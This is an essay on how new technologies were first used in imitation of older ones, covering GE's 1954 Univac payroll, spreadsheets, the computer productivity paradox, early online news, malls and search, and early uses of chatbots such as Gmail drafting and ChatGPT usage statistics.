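General Electric (GE) was the first American company to buy a computer mainly for office work. In January 1954 it took delivery of a Univac, made by the office-machine company Remington Rand, at its new appliance factory in Louisville, Kentucky. Computerworld's *GE Appliance Park still an IT innovator* (2001) gives the price as $1.2 million and the weight as 30 tons. (J. Lyons, a British catering company known for its tea and cakes, had built its own office computer, LEO, three years earlier. It ran a payroll too.)

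GE announced the purchase in the Harvard Business Review, claiming that the machine would pay for itself by handling the payroll of 5,000 employees for two hours a day. Joseph Glickauf, who led the project for the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, thought it would process 10,000 employees in two hours. On the first attempt it had not finished after 40 hours, so it was running at less than a twentieth of the expected speed.

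The programmers had underestimated how much the clerks did. GE paid some people by the hour, some by the piece and some by salary, on several scales. A clerk who found a mistake on a form fixed it or asked somebody, but the computer stopped, and someone had to correct the error and rerun the program. The team worked day and night for seven months to rewrite the program. By one account, it could not handle the full payroll until late 1956, and several people who were there said that GE dismissed Roddy Osborn, the manager who had championed the machine. Reports of the trouble gave other potential buyers "the jitters", according to the Computer History Museum's *Making UNIVAC a Business*.

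GE's manufacturing control system for its dishwasher department was working long before the payroll. Grad (2006), in *The First Commercial Computer Application at General Electric*, recalls spending three months writing the system, which handled materials, inventory and factory schedules, and three more debugging it at night on a Univac in New York. He thinks the much larger size of the payroll team may have been part of the payroll's problem. Computerworld reports that the Univac eventually saved GE millions of dollars, through lower inventories as well as fewer payroll clerks.

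Both systems did jobs that existed before them. When Grad joined GE's steam turbine division, it was already using punched cards to manage the flow of work through its factory.

### What carried over from the tabulating room

Payroll was a sensible first choice for an office computer because it was done every week, it took a lot of arithmetic, and many companies already had the data on cards. Computerising it also did not change managers' own work. Haigh describes a firm that followed the advice of a consultant with a punched-card background and deliberately mechanised its existing system, because the clerks would have enough trouble getting used to the machine without also learning new procedures.

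In one survey, half of the American firms with more than 5,000 office workers had a large computer in 1957, and all the firms that had one still ran punched-card machines beside it. The main office jobs on the computers were payroll, inventory and sales statistics, the same as on the punched-card machines.

Punched cards also remained in use. Univac sold a keyboard that recorded directly onto magnetic tape, but the 1957 manual *Univac II Programming* lists converters for 80- and 90-column cards in its contents. Keypunch operators made up most of the staff at a typical computer installation.

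The habit of working in batches also carried over from punched cards. A computer had to read a reel of tape from one end to the other, so finding a single customer's record could mean going through the whole file. Offices therefore saved up the day's or week's changes, sorted them into the same order as the master file, and ran the two together, as they had done with stacks of cards. Managers looked up figures in printed reports, some so big that they arrived by handcart. Sorting on tape was so slow that GE had three clerks put the pay cheques in order by hand. By the late 1950s IBM was selling disks that gave direct access to any record, so an office could process each transaction as it came in.

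Companies also kept their punched-card staff. Operators learned to run the computers, and their supervisors became managers of "data processing", a name that IBM applied to both its old and new machines. IBM earned more from punched cards than from computers until 1962. In 1967 the consultant Richard Canning reported that many in business still saw data processing as "the old tabulating operation with chromium plating".

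Haigh concludes that office computers in the 1950s did almost nothing that punched cards or clerks couldn't do, and almost certainly cost more. Later studies found that automating an office eliminated at most a quarter of its clerks, and sometimes none. Even by the optimistic estimates of the time, buying a computer made sense only if it lasted much longer than five years, but by the end of the decade transistors had made the first generation obsolete.

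Computers took over punched-card work even though people were already imagining better uses for them. In 1951 the head of methods at Shell Oil wrote that paperwork might disappear entirely. At a Harvard conference in 1955, Herbert Simon and others discussed using computers to make management decisions, and a 1956 article warned managers against merely automating what they already did. The enthusiasts expected change to come much faster than it did, and the planners who expected thirty customers greatly underestimated the market.

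### The spreadsheet

Grad recalls that many businesses took notice of computers after a Univac predicted Eisenhower's landslide on television in 1952. They wondered why it couldn't also forecast sales or carry out "what-if" financial analyses. Grad was writing half a century later and may have taken the phrase "what-if" from a later period, but the idea certainly existed in the 1950s and took about 25 years to reach ordinary managers.

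In 1978 Daniel Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, watched a professor work through a financial plan on a blackboard. Whenever a number changed, the professor had to erase and rewrite everything that depended on it. Bricklin and a friend, Robert Frankston, wrote VisiCalc, a program that went on sale in 1979 for the Apple II personal computer.

VisiCalc's screen had rows and columns like a page from an accountant's ledger, but a cell could hold a formula instead of a number. Suppose a shop expects sales of $10,000 in January, growing by 2 per cent a month. Its goods cost 60 per cent of sales, and rent is $3,000 a month. The plan for the year has rows for sales, cost of goods, rent and profit, and shows a profit of $1,973 in December.

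The owner now wants to see the plan with sales growing by only 1 per cent. On paper, 33 figures have to change, three for each month after January. In a spreadsheet the owner changes one cell, and December's profit becomes $1,463, about a quarter less. Trying 3 per cent, or a higher rent, is just as easy. People who had time to work out a plan once could now work it out fifty times.

By the definitions used for the earlier cases, this is a new use with an old form, though the use wasn't entirely new. In 1969 René Pardo and Remy Landau wrote LANPAR, a program that telephone companies used for budgeting on large shared computers. But few managers had access to such a machine, and almost nobody would have recalculated a plan by hand fifty times.

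The missing complement was a cheap computer that one person could sit in front of. In July 1979, before VisiCalc was on sale, the investment analyst Benjamin Rosen suggested that it might drive demand for personal computers. The planners of the 1950s seem not to have foreseen that managers and accountants would build their own models. They had expected mathematicians to build them for top management.

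In 2015 the American radio programme Planet Money estimated that the United States had about 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks than in 1980, and about 600,000 more accountants. The spreadsheet was not the only cause of these changes, but the figures suggest that businesses wanted more calculation once it became cheaper.

### Solow's paradox

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour in American business grew by about 2.7 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, but only about 1.5 per cent a year from then until the mid-1990s. Firms bought more and more computers throughout the slow period.

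Economists offered several explanations. Computers might be helping in ways the statistics miss, such as by letting bank customers withdraw cash at midnight. Firms might have been wasting their money, or using computers to take business from each other, which does not raise total output. There might also not yet have been enough computers to matter. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that in 1975 computer equipment and software made up more than 5 per cent of the capital stock in only about six of 62 American industries, and that some industries adopted them on a significant scale only after 1985.

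In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David explained this as the same kind of delay that factories had gone through with electric motors. If he was right, firms that reorganised should already be getting more out of their computers than firms that hadn't, and national productivity should eventually grow faster.

### Computers and reorganised firms

Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested the idea about firms in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002). They used data on computers, workers and output at about 300 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. They also surveyed the companies in the mid-1990s about how work was organised, and combined the answers into one score. A company scored highly if it used self-managing teams, promoted people for teamwork, and let workers decide the pace and method of their jobs.

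Companies with high scores tended to have more computers and more educated workers, and computers added more to their output than to that of other companies. In an earlier article from 1998, Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported that firms that combined computers with decentralised work were about 5 per cent more productive than firms that did neither. They also found that firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off than if they had not bought them.

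Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Beyond Computation* (2000) gives the example of a medical products maker, which they called MacroMed, that bought computer-controlled machinery that could switch quickly between products. Its workers had learned on the old machines that switching was expensive, so they kept making long runs of the same product. The company got the benefits only after it moved the equipment to a new site with a hand-picked group of young employees who didn't know the old rules.

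This evidence supports David's account, but it has a serious weakness. The researchers did not choose which firms reorganised, so good management may explain why the same firms had good teams, good computers and high productivity. They also measured organisation only once, so they could not see what followed when firms changed. Still, good management explains this pattern less easily than it would explain a simple link between computers and productivity, because it doesn't obviously make each computer worth more, though it might.

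### The productivity J-curve

If reorganising a firm is an investment, the usual statistics leave it out. Statisticians count a new machine as output when somebody makes it and as capital when somebody uses it, but they count a new way of working as neither. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, works out how this omission affects measured productivity.

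Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. It installs computers and takes ten workers off production for two years to redesign how everyone works. The redesign makes the other 90 workers 5 per cent more productive in the second year, and all 100 workers 10 per cent more productive in the third.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Measured output | Measured output per worker | Output per worker if redesign counts |
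|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10.0m | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 10 | $9.45m | $94,500 | $104,500 |
| 3 | 0 | $11.0m | $110,000 | $110,000 |

In the last column, each redesigner's time is valued at $100,000. The measured figure falls by 10 per cent and then rises above its starting point, roughly in a J shape. In the third year it rises by 16 per cent, although the real improvement is about 5 per cent.

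Total factor productivity is also mismeasured in the third year. The firm has spent working time worth $2 million on the redesign. If that investment has to earn 15 per cent a year, $300,000 of the extra $1 million is the return on it. Statisticians don't know the investment exists, so they attribute the whole $1 million to greater efficiency.

The three economists estimated the size of these hidden investments from how much more investors pay for companies with a lot of computers and software than the equipment itself cost. They calculated that by the end of 2017 American total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure. The estimate depends on the stock market correctly valuing what companies own. The theory is also hard to refute during a slump, because any disappointing year could be the bottom of a J-curve.

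### David's forecast after 1995 and after 2004

David had urged patience without naming a year. Productivity growth sped up in about 1995, roughly 41 years after GE's Univac arrived. The productivity surge in American factories began about 38 years after Edison opened Pearl Street. Jovanovic and Rousseau count from a later date, when the median industry got 1 per cent of its power from electricity or held 1 per cent of its capital in computers and software. That was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers, so the wait was about 25 years in both cases. The match is impressive, but David could also have claimed success if the upturn had come in 1990 or 2005.

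The table gives average yearly growth in the United States. The figures for output per hour are the ones Syverson used in a 2017 article, and those for total factor productivity come from Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), whose periods differ by a year or so.

| Period | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s to mid-1990s | 1.5% | 0.57% |
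| Mid-1990s to 2004 | 2.8% | 1.03% |
| 2004 to mid-2010s | 1.3% | 0.40% |

Economists argued about the upturn while it was happening. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve attributed about two-thirds of it to information technology. Gordon replied in 2000 that, after allowing for the economic boom, productivity growth had not increased at all outside durable-goods manufacturing, which includes computers. If so, computers had done little to raise productivity in the industries that used them. The McKinsey Global Institute reported in 2001 that six industries accounted for nearly all of the net acceleration. One was retailing, where Walmart had reorganised its stores and supply chain and its competitors had to copy it. This finding supports David's argument better than Gordon's does, though the gains were concentrated in a few industries.

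Then growth fell back. John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that the slowdown began before the financial crisis and was largest in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. Gordon thinks offices had completed a one-time switch from paper to computers and the internet by about 2004.

Others attribute the slowdown to mismeasurement, since a free map or video on a phone adds little to recorded output. Syverson, who co-wrote the J-curve paper, doubted this in the 2017 article. By 2015 the slowdown had cost the United States almost $3 trillion a year in output, far more than most estimates of what free digital services are worth. Correcting for the J-curve doesn't settle the matter either, because the correction built up over several decades and statistics before 2004 also missed hidden investment.

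In 2013 Syverson pointed out that productivity growth during electrification had also come in two waves, separated by a slowdown from the mid-1920s to the early 1930s. If computers followed the same pattern, a second wave could still have been coming, but one earlier case is weak evidence.

Jovanovic and Rousseau expected American growth to be higher in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s, and in 2005 they still thought the full effect of information technology was to come. Over the next decade, output per hour grew about half as fast as it had in the 1950s and 1960s.

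## Early internet services modelled on print, shops and television

Around 1980, while offices were switching from paper to computers, companies began trying to sell computer services to people at home. This was more than ten years before the web, and most of the companies modelled their services on something familiar, such as a newspaper, a shopping centre, a library catalogue or television.

### Electronic newspapers

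Knight-Ridder, the newspaper chain that owned the Miami Herald, sent a small team to England in 1979 to study videotex, a system in which a central computer sent pages of text and simple pictures over a telephone line to a television set. Knight-Ridder and AT&T launched their own version, Viewtron, in Miami on 30 October 1983.

According to the journalism institute Poynter (2003), Viewtron customers bought a single-purpose terminal for $600 to $900, then paid $12 a month and $1 an hour for the telephone line. They could read the Herald the night before it was delivered, look up flights, check a bank balance and order a meal. After a year Viewtron had 2,700 subscribers.

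In 1985 Knight-Ridder began selling software that connected ordinary personal computers to Viewtron, its videotext service. Subscriptions rose from about 3,000 to more than 20,000 in six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986). But Viewtron was still losing money, and the company closed it in March 1986 after spending more than $50 million, or about $2,500 for each subscriber it had at the end.

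Roger Fidler, who worked on Viewtron, says in the Shorenstein Center's oral history *The Teletext/Videotex Era* that the team wrongly assumed newspaper content would attract people most. The team's own research showed that email, online chat, auctions and games did more to drive use. Customers told interviewers they wanted news but spent their time on other things.

A rival service in California, Times Mirror's Gateway, had the opposite experience. Its managing editor wrote in AJR's *The Videotex Debacle* (1994) that news consistently got the highest ratings, so the company hired more editors. But about 60 per cent of subscribers left every month. They may have liked news more than the rest of the service without liking the service enough to keep it.

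Videotex also lacked complementary products. The Los Angeles Times' *Times Mirror to End Its Gateway Videotex Service* reported that American homes had about 12 million personal computers, but only about 1 million owners had a modem, which connects a computer to a telephone line. At most 6 per cent of modem owners lived in Gateway's market, so the service had at most about 60,000 possible customers.

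Newspapers tried again in the 1990s, first through subscription services such as America Online (AOL) and then on the web. By April 1998, more than 750 North American dailies had websites, according to Slate. Most of these sites reprinted the paper. When the New York Times opened its site in January 1996, it offered "most of the news and feature articles" from that day's printed edition, according to Palo Alto Online's *Timeline*.

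Many of the people who built these sites knew they shouldn't copy print. In *Early to the game but late to learn how to play*, Yelvington recalls that he and others who worked on online news in 1993–95 loudly declared that they would not do so, "and then we did it anyway". He knew from running an electronic bulletin board as a hobby that people went online mainly to interact with each other. But he worked for a newspaper, and its staff knew how to produce newspapers.

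Newspapers also found it hard to charge for online news. The San Jose Mercury News put its content on the web early in 1995, began charging readers $4.95 a month that April, and dropped the fee in May 1998 because so much other news was free online (Poynter, 2025).

Newspaper websites survived, but the business behind them did poorly. In a printed paper, advertisements for jobs and used cars helped pay for reports on the city council. On the web, other companies could offer each part separately. Monster Board, a job site founded in 1994, took help-wanted advertising from newspapers, according to the Shorenstein Center's *The Return of Newspapers*. Bob Ryan, a former Mercury News editor, told Poynter that the real competitor had been Google. In a comment on the article, a former colleague instead blamed Craigslist, a site for free classified advertisements.

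Newspaper publishers foresaw part of this. In 1980 they lobbied Congress to stop AT&T from launching an electronic Yellow Pages. Slate reports that when a senator asked Katharine Graham of the Washington Post whether the publishers' real worry was losing their advertising base, she replied, "You're damn right it is." Publishers did later lose that advertising, but not to AT&T.

### Online shopping malls

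An online mall gathered many retailers at one address, as a shopping centre does, and its owner usually charged them for a place in it. The telephone company MCI opened one in 1995 and gave it up the following year. IBM's mall, World Avenue, lasted from 1996 to 1997.

Shoppers go to a physical mall because it saves them driving from one shop to another, so retailers will pay high rent to be there. Online malls don't offer this advantage because every shop on the web is one click away, so a retailer gains little from joining one.

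The online shops that did well offered something a mall could not. Amazon and eBay both opened in 1995. Amazon advertised a million book titles, several times as many as the largest bookshop could hold. eBay let strangers sell things to each other at auction. Buyers had to send money to people they had never met, so eBay had buyers and sellers rate each other in public.

Online malls later returned in a different form. Amazon began letting other merchants sell on its site in 2000, and the Chinese company Alibaba opened Taobao Mall, a site for established brands, in 2008. These companies had what the malls of 1996 lacked, including millions of regular customers, good search and trusted ways to pay. The idea of an online mall could work, but the first versions offered retailers very little for their rent.

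Forecasters also got the size of the market roughly right but the date wrong. In 1983 the consulting firm Booz Allen & Hamilton predicted that electronic retailing would be worth $50 billion to $60 billion by the mid-1990s. According to Poynter, American online retail sales were about $70 billion almost twenty years after that forecast.

### Yahoo's directory

In 1994 two Stanford graduate students, Jerry Yang and David Filo, started a list of websites sorted by topic, which they soon renamed Yahoo. It worked much like a library's subject catalogue. An editor visited each site, wrote a short description and put the site in a category. A 1996 Wired article, quoted in paradox1x's *Seek and Ye Shall Find (Maybe)*, gave the example of a site that tracked pollution, which went under Society and Culture, then Environment and Nature, then Pollution. By then almost 800,000 people a day were using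 the directory.

People could find things more easily with the Yahoo directory than with the automatic search engines of the time, according to Search Engine Land's *The Yahoo Directory* (2014). The directory grew from 36,000 sites in April 1995 (Los Angeles Times, 1995) to more than 500,000 at the end of 1996 and more than 1.2 million at the end of 1998, by Yahoo's count. But its editors could not keep up, and from about 1996 to 1999 new sites waited a long time for a listing.

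In 1998 the directory grew by about 450,000 sites, or 1,230 a day. *Practical Issues for Automated Categorization of Web Sites*, a paper from around 2000, estimated that the web had about a billion pages, with 1.5 million more added every day. The figures are not directly comparable because a site can have many pages, but hiring more editors could not have closed a gap that large.

In 2002 Yahoo began showing Google's results first and its own listings second. It closed the directory at the end of 2014.

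### Interactive television in Orlando

In January 1993 the media company Time Warner announced its Full Service Network, which would let customers in the suburbs of Orlando, Florida, order films, shop, play games and check their bank accounts on their televisions with a remote control. Since television already reached nearly every American home, many people expected digital services to arrive that way. In April 1993 a cover story in Time magazine, which Time Warner owned, treated the internet as the "dark horse" in a race that telephone and cable companies were leading, as its author recalls in *The Info Highway* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2010).

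The network opened on 14 December 1994, eight months late. In January 1995 it had seven homes, according to *Interactive Television*, an essay on the industry, and it eventually reached about 4,000. Next TV's *Orlando Revisited* reports that each home needed a terminal costing about $4,500. Time Warner never disclosed the total cost, but press estimates ranged from $300 million to $500 million, or $75,000 to $125,000 per home. Much of that money paid for research that no cable company would have had to repeat.

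Customers in Time Warner's trial could rewind and pause films, order from Pizza Hut and buy from mail-order catalogues. Postage stamps were reportedly the most popular purchase. The company announced in April 1997 that it would end the trial.

Shopping, news and banking moved to the web. Anyone could publish a web page, whereas a company that wanted to reach the Orlando customers had to write software for one cable network with 4,000 homes. Films on demand did better. Time Warner applied what its engineers had learned in Orlando to its later cable systems, and internet streaming eventually made films on demand ordinary. The network's planners had therefore correctly identified a very large use for digital networks, watching films at home, which imitated an old use.

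### Four uses without a close precedent

Some later services had no obvious counterpart in print, shops or television. All of them relied on large numbers of people contributing something, often without meaning to.

**Ranking pages by links.** In 1998 Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, described PageRank, a way of scoring web pages by the links that point to them. A page earns a high score if many pages link to it, and a link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself scores highly. A page with several links divides its influence equally among them. For a web of *N* pages, the rule is:

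score of a page = 0.15/*N* + 0.85 × the sum, over every page that links to it, of (that page's score ÷ the number of links on it)

In a web of three pages, A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Solving the three equations together gives A a score of 0.39, B 0.21 and C 0.40. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores higher because its link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links to nothing else. B gets only half of A's influence because A also links to C.

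Page and Brin based their ranking of web pages on scholarship, where researchers had long judged papers by how often others cited them. Their method depended on the links that millions of people had made for their own reasons by 1998. A program could treat all these links as judgements about which pages were worth visiting, whereas Yahoo's editors had judged pages one at a time.

In 1998 a company called GoTo began auctioning advertising places beside the results for particular search words, charging advertisers only when someone clicked. In 2002 Google adopted a version that also took account of how often people clicked on each advertisement.

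Suppose a florist bids $2 a click and one searcher in 100 clicks on its advertisement, while a second florist bids $1 and three in 100 click. The first advertisement is worth 2 cents to Google each time it appears and the second is worth 3 cents, so the second florist gets the top place. It pays just enough per click to stay ahead of the first florist's 2 cents, which is about 67 cents. Google earns 2 cents per search, the same as if the first florist had won and paid its full bid, but three times as many searchers click.

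The printed Yellow Pages had already shown advertisements to people looking for a florist. Search advertising added an auction for every search, including searches so rare that no salesperson would have priced them. This required a search engine with many users, a way to count clicks, and online payment, so that a small shop could buy advertising without talking to anyone.

Wikipedia grew out of Nupedia, a more traditional free online encyclopaedia that Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started in 2000. Experts wrote Nupedia's articles and other experts reviewed them in seven steps. It produced about a dozen articles in its first year. In January 2001 Wales and Sanger added Wikipedia, a site that anyone could edit, to supply drafts for Nupedia. Wikipedia had about 20,000 articles within a year.

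Wikipedia was built on the wiki, a kind of website whose readers can change its pages. Ward Cunningham, an American programmer, had released the first one in 1995. Wikis came to keep every earlier version of a page, so a reader could undo vandalism with less effort than the vandal had spent. A free licence also assured contributors that nobody could take their work and stop others from using it. Wikipedia still arranged articles under headwords, as a printed encyclopaedia does, but it organised the work of producing them differently.

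**Feeds built from users' own posts.** Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006. Users had previously visited their friends' pages one by one, and the feed gathered all their friends' new posts in one place. Someone with 200 friends who each post twice a day has 400 new posts a day and may read 40, so the program picks the ones it estimates that person is most likely to respond to.

Hundreds of thousands of users joined a protest against Facebook's News Feed, but they kept using it. The feed depended on people having already listed their friends, whereas newspapers had no record of which of their readers knew each other. The feed grew enormously once people carried phones with cameras.

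### Email and hypertext

Some internet uses did not begin as copies of anything, or outgrew their planned role within a few years. The American military research agency ARPA built the ARPANET, which first connected computers in 1969, mainly so that researchers could use each other's machines. Lawrence Roberts, who planned it, had written in 1967 that sending messages was not an important reason to build such a network. Ray Tomlinson, an engineer, sent the first email between its computers in 1971, and by 1973 email made up about three-quarters of the traffic.

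Email imitated the office memo, down to the "cc" line for carbon copies. ARPANET's planned use was new, but email became more popular. Some people had expected this. In 1968 J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had both run the ARPA office that paid for the network, predicted that people would soon communicate better through a machine than face to face.

Hypertext, or text with links that a reader can follow, was a new technology, although cross-references in printed encyclopaedias are a distant ancestor. The American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined linked documents on microfilm in 1945, and Ted Nelson coined the word "hypertext" in the 1960s. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the web in 1989 to help physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, keep track of their projects. Its first popular use there was an old one, looking up telephone numbers in the CERN phone book.

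### Forecasts from 1990 to 1995

The best collection of predictions from this period is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*. A professor and 65 undergraduates compiled more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people from books, articles and speeches. They did not mark the predictions as right or wrong, so the judgments below are based on what happened later.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
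|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | Michael Eisner, head of Disney | Interactive television will not be "the center of the universe" | Right |
| November 1993 | Mitch Kapor, software entrepreneur | Anyone with a camcorder should be able to sell goods or start a video show on the network | Right, though he put it as a hope; YouTube opened in 2005 |
| Early 1995 | Forrester Research | Interactive services will reach homes through the computer and the internet, not television | Right |
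| 1995 | Bill Gates, head of Microsoft | People will pay in shops, and send their children money, with a pocket computer | Right, about twenty years later |
| 1995 | Clifford Stoll, astronomer and writer | The telephone and the computer will not merge | Wrong |
| February 1995 | Clifford Stoll | No online database will replace the daily newspaper | Wrong for most readers |
| February 1995 | Nicholas Negroponte, MIT Media Lab | Software will read all the news and print a paper "in an edition of one" | Partly right |
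| December 1995 | Robert Metcalfe, inventor of Ethernet | The internet will "catastrophically collapse" in 1996 | Wrong |

A success rate cannot be calculated from these eight cases, because they were chosen from a set that was itself selected. They do show that technical knowledge did not guarantee an accurate forecast. Metcalfe, who had invented the standard way of connecting computers in an office, expected security breaches and too much traffic to bring the internet down. When that did not happen, he put his column in a blender and swallowed it in front of an audience. Stoll had been online for two decades when he made his mistaken forecast.

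Stoll's mistake was to judge the internet by what it could do in 1995. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* quotes him asking why, if shops were about to become obsolete, his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, which was a fair point at the time. He also called the internet a "wasteland of unfiltered data" because it had no editors or reviewers, six years before Wikipedia launched. The predictions he mocked included working from home and shopping by modem, so plenty of people must have been making them.

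Some forecasts held up because they were vague. Negroponte also correctly predicted that wholly new content and economic models would emerge, but he named none of them. A Wired writer suggested in 1993 that interactive television might bring advertisements aimed at one consumer or a network of citizen-broadcasters. Both arrived, but on the web rather than television.

Negroponte's personal newspaper came close to describing a feed, but he imagined software choosing from professional news, not from friends' posts. Kapor correctly expected ordinary people to make the programmes, but he did not say how a viewer would find one show among millions or who would pay for it. Link-based ranking and advertising auctions solved these problems, but neither appears in any of the eight forecasts.

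## What language models were first used for

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". By 5 December it had more than a million registered users (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*). People typed messages to a language model and got replies, as in a messaging app. The empty text box didn't show what it could be used for, so users had to find out for themselves. Meanwhile, software companies began adding language models to programs they already sold.

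### The Gmail drafting button

Pete Koomen, a programmer and partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator, compared many of these additions to horseless carriages. His main example in *AI Horseless Carriages* (2025) is a Gmail feature that drafts an email from a short instruction. Koomen asked it to tell his boss that his daughter had woken up with the flu and he would not be coming in. The draft was correct and formal, and sounded nothing like him. His instruction was 28 words long and the email he would have written himself was 16, so asking for the draft took more effort than writing the email.

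A language model receives all its instructions as text, which software companies usually divide in two. The system prompt contains standing instructions that apply to every request, and the user prompt contains the request itself. Google writes Gmail's system prompt and keeps it secret. Koomen wrote his own, describing a busy 43-year-old man who prefers one-line emails. With it, the same request produced an 11-word note that he called perfect. He used gpt-4o-mini, a small and cheap model even then, which suggests that the problem was Gmail's design rather than the ability of language models.

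Even the better draft saved him almost no time, because an email in his style is about as long as the request for it. Koomen concluded that language models are better at reading and transforming text than at writing it from scratch. He therefore built a demonstration of a different assistant, which reads the inbox:

1. The user writes standing instructions for handling each kind of email.
2. The model reads every message and gives it a label and a priority.
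3. It archives the messages that need no attention and drafts replies to some of the others.
4. The user checks the results and rewrites the instructions where they went wrong.

The assistant can act only through tools that a developer has written, so it cannot send email without a tool for doing so. Koomen thinks most AI applications should be "agent builders, not agents". Developers would supply the tools, templates and a screen for checking the work, and users would write the instructions.

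He blames Gmail's design on the way companies have always made software. Programming was hard, so developers decided how a program behaved in general and users only filled in the particulars. Splitting the prompt in two let companies keep this arrangement. Gmail's feature therefore imitates how the software industry is organised as well as the job of writing an email.

Koomen goes too far when he writes that the first tools built with a new technology "inevitably fail" because they mimic old ways. Edison's copy of gas lighting found customers, and so did the engines that pumped water for waterwheels. Koomen's email is also close to the worst case for a drafting tool, since it consists of facts he had to type anyway. Someone who has to complain to an insurer in a second language would gain much more from the same tool.

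Three days after Koomen's essay, the software entrepreneur Elias Torres replied with *Why I'm Not Building Horseless Carriages* (2025). He agreed that Gmail's drafts were generic and overly formal, but thought most people wanted better results, not more control. At his previous company, Drift, the 200 employees who looked after thousands of customers wrote from templates and guidelines. He argued that as a company grows, consistency matters more than personal style. His new company, Agency, was building agents to take people out of 90 per cent of customer communications.

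Torres was defending his own product, and the two men had different kinds of email in mind. Later evidence gives each of them some support. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which covers its business customers up to June 2026, defines "frontier firms" as the tenth that use AI most heavily per person. In a given week, 19 per cent of active users at those firms used "skills", which are reusable instructions for a model, compared with 3 per cent at typical firms. Few office workers, then, used standing instructions, as Torres would have expected. But skills were more common at the firms that used AI most, and OpenAI's example is a sales team's own playbook, which is much closer to what Koomen wanted than a prompt written by Google.

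### What people ask chatbots

The most detailed study of chatbot use comes from Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and two universities. They randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher read them. The sample leaves out company accounts, users who gave their age as under 18, and people who had opted out of having their messages used for training.

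| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Making or analysing images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | about 5% |

Over roughly the same year, the share of ChatGPT messages related to paid work fell from 47 to 27 per cent. Work messages more than tripled, to about 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold.

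OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) still shows much the same order of uses, led by practical guidance, writing and information-seeking, among more than a billion users. Images and other media had reached 7.8 per cent of messages and were growing fastest. People were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as outside work. The figures exclude company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so they understate business and technical uses.

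Anthropic, which makes Claude, samples conversations every day and uses a classifier to sort them into more than 30 kinds of output. In June, Anthropic (2026) found that the most common outputs were explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Personal conversations rose from about 35 per cent on weekdays to just under half at weekends.

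The two companies' figures are hard to compare, because one company sorts messages by what the user wanted and the other sorts whole conversations by what the model produced. Both also rely on a model to guess people's purposes, though Chatterji and colleagues checked their model's guesses against human judgements of a public set of conversations.

### Old jobs and new ones

Most of the large categories of use are tasks that people already did in other ways. They looked facts up in search engines and took their drafts to editors or translators. In about two-thirds of writing-related messages, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by editing, summarising or translating it. This fits Koomen's view that language models are more useful for working on existing text than for writing new text.

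Uses of language models are harder to sort into old and new than uses of steam or electricity, because language models often do what a person did before. People can do nearly everything a chatbot does, so almost no use is strictly new. But human help is expensive and often limited to office hours, so some uses are new in the sense that hardly anyone tried them before. Anthropic found that requests for sleep advice peak at around 5 a.m., when there are few people to ask.

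| Use | Who or what did it before | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts and products | Search engines, reference books | Imitative |
| Editing, translating and drafting | Editors, translators, clerks | Imitative |
| Tutoring and how-to advice | Teachers, manuals, friends | Imitative, but much cheaper |
| Writing code for a product | Programmers | Imitative |
| Writing a small program to use once | Hardly anyone | New |
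| Confiding in a machine | Simple chatbots, which did it badly | New, for an old need |

Small programs are the clearest case. A task that would come up only once was rarely worth a day of a programmer's time, so people did it by hand or not at all. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of the work OpenAI's business staff did with Codex, its coding agent. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that scientists may come to treat software as disposable, which would disrupt institutions' rules for reviewing and licensing it. Spreadsheets similarly made it practical for managers to build a financial model for a single decision.

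Users seem to find more uses over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that after six months, people had tried twice as many of the 53 kinds of task the company tracks as they had in their first month. This overstates the change, because the count includes every kind of task a person has ever tried and so can only rise. But the same users were also sending 50 per cent more messages a day, which is not a cumulative measure.

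### Companions

Makers of chatbots have been surprised more than once to find people using them for companionship. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that picked out words in a user's sentence and turned them into a question, as a psychotherapist might. He recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room.

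In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with a new one. So many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology.

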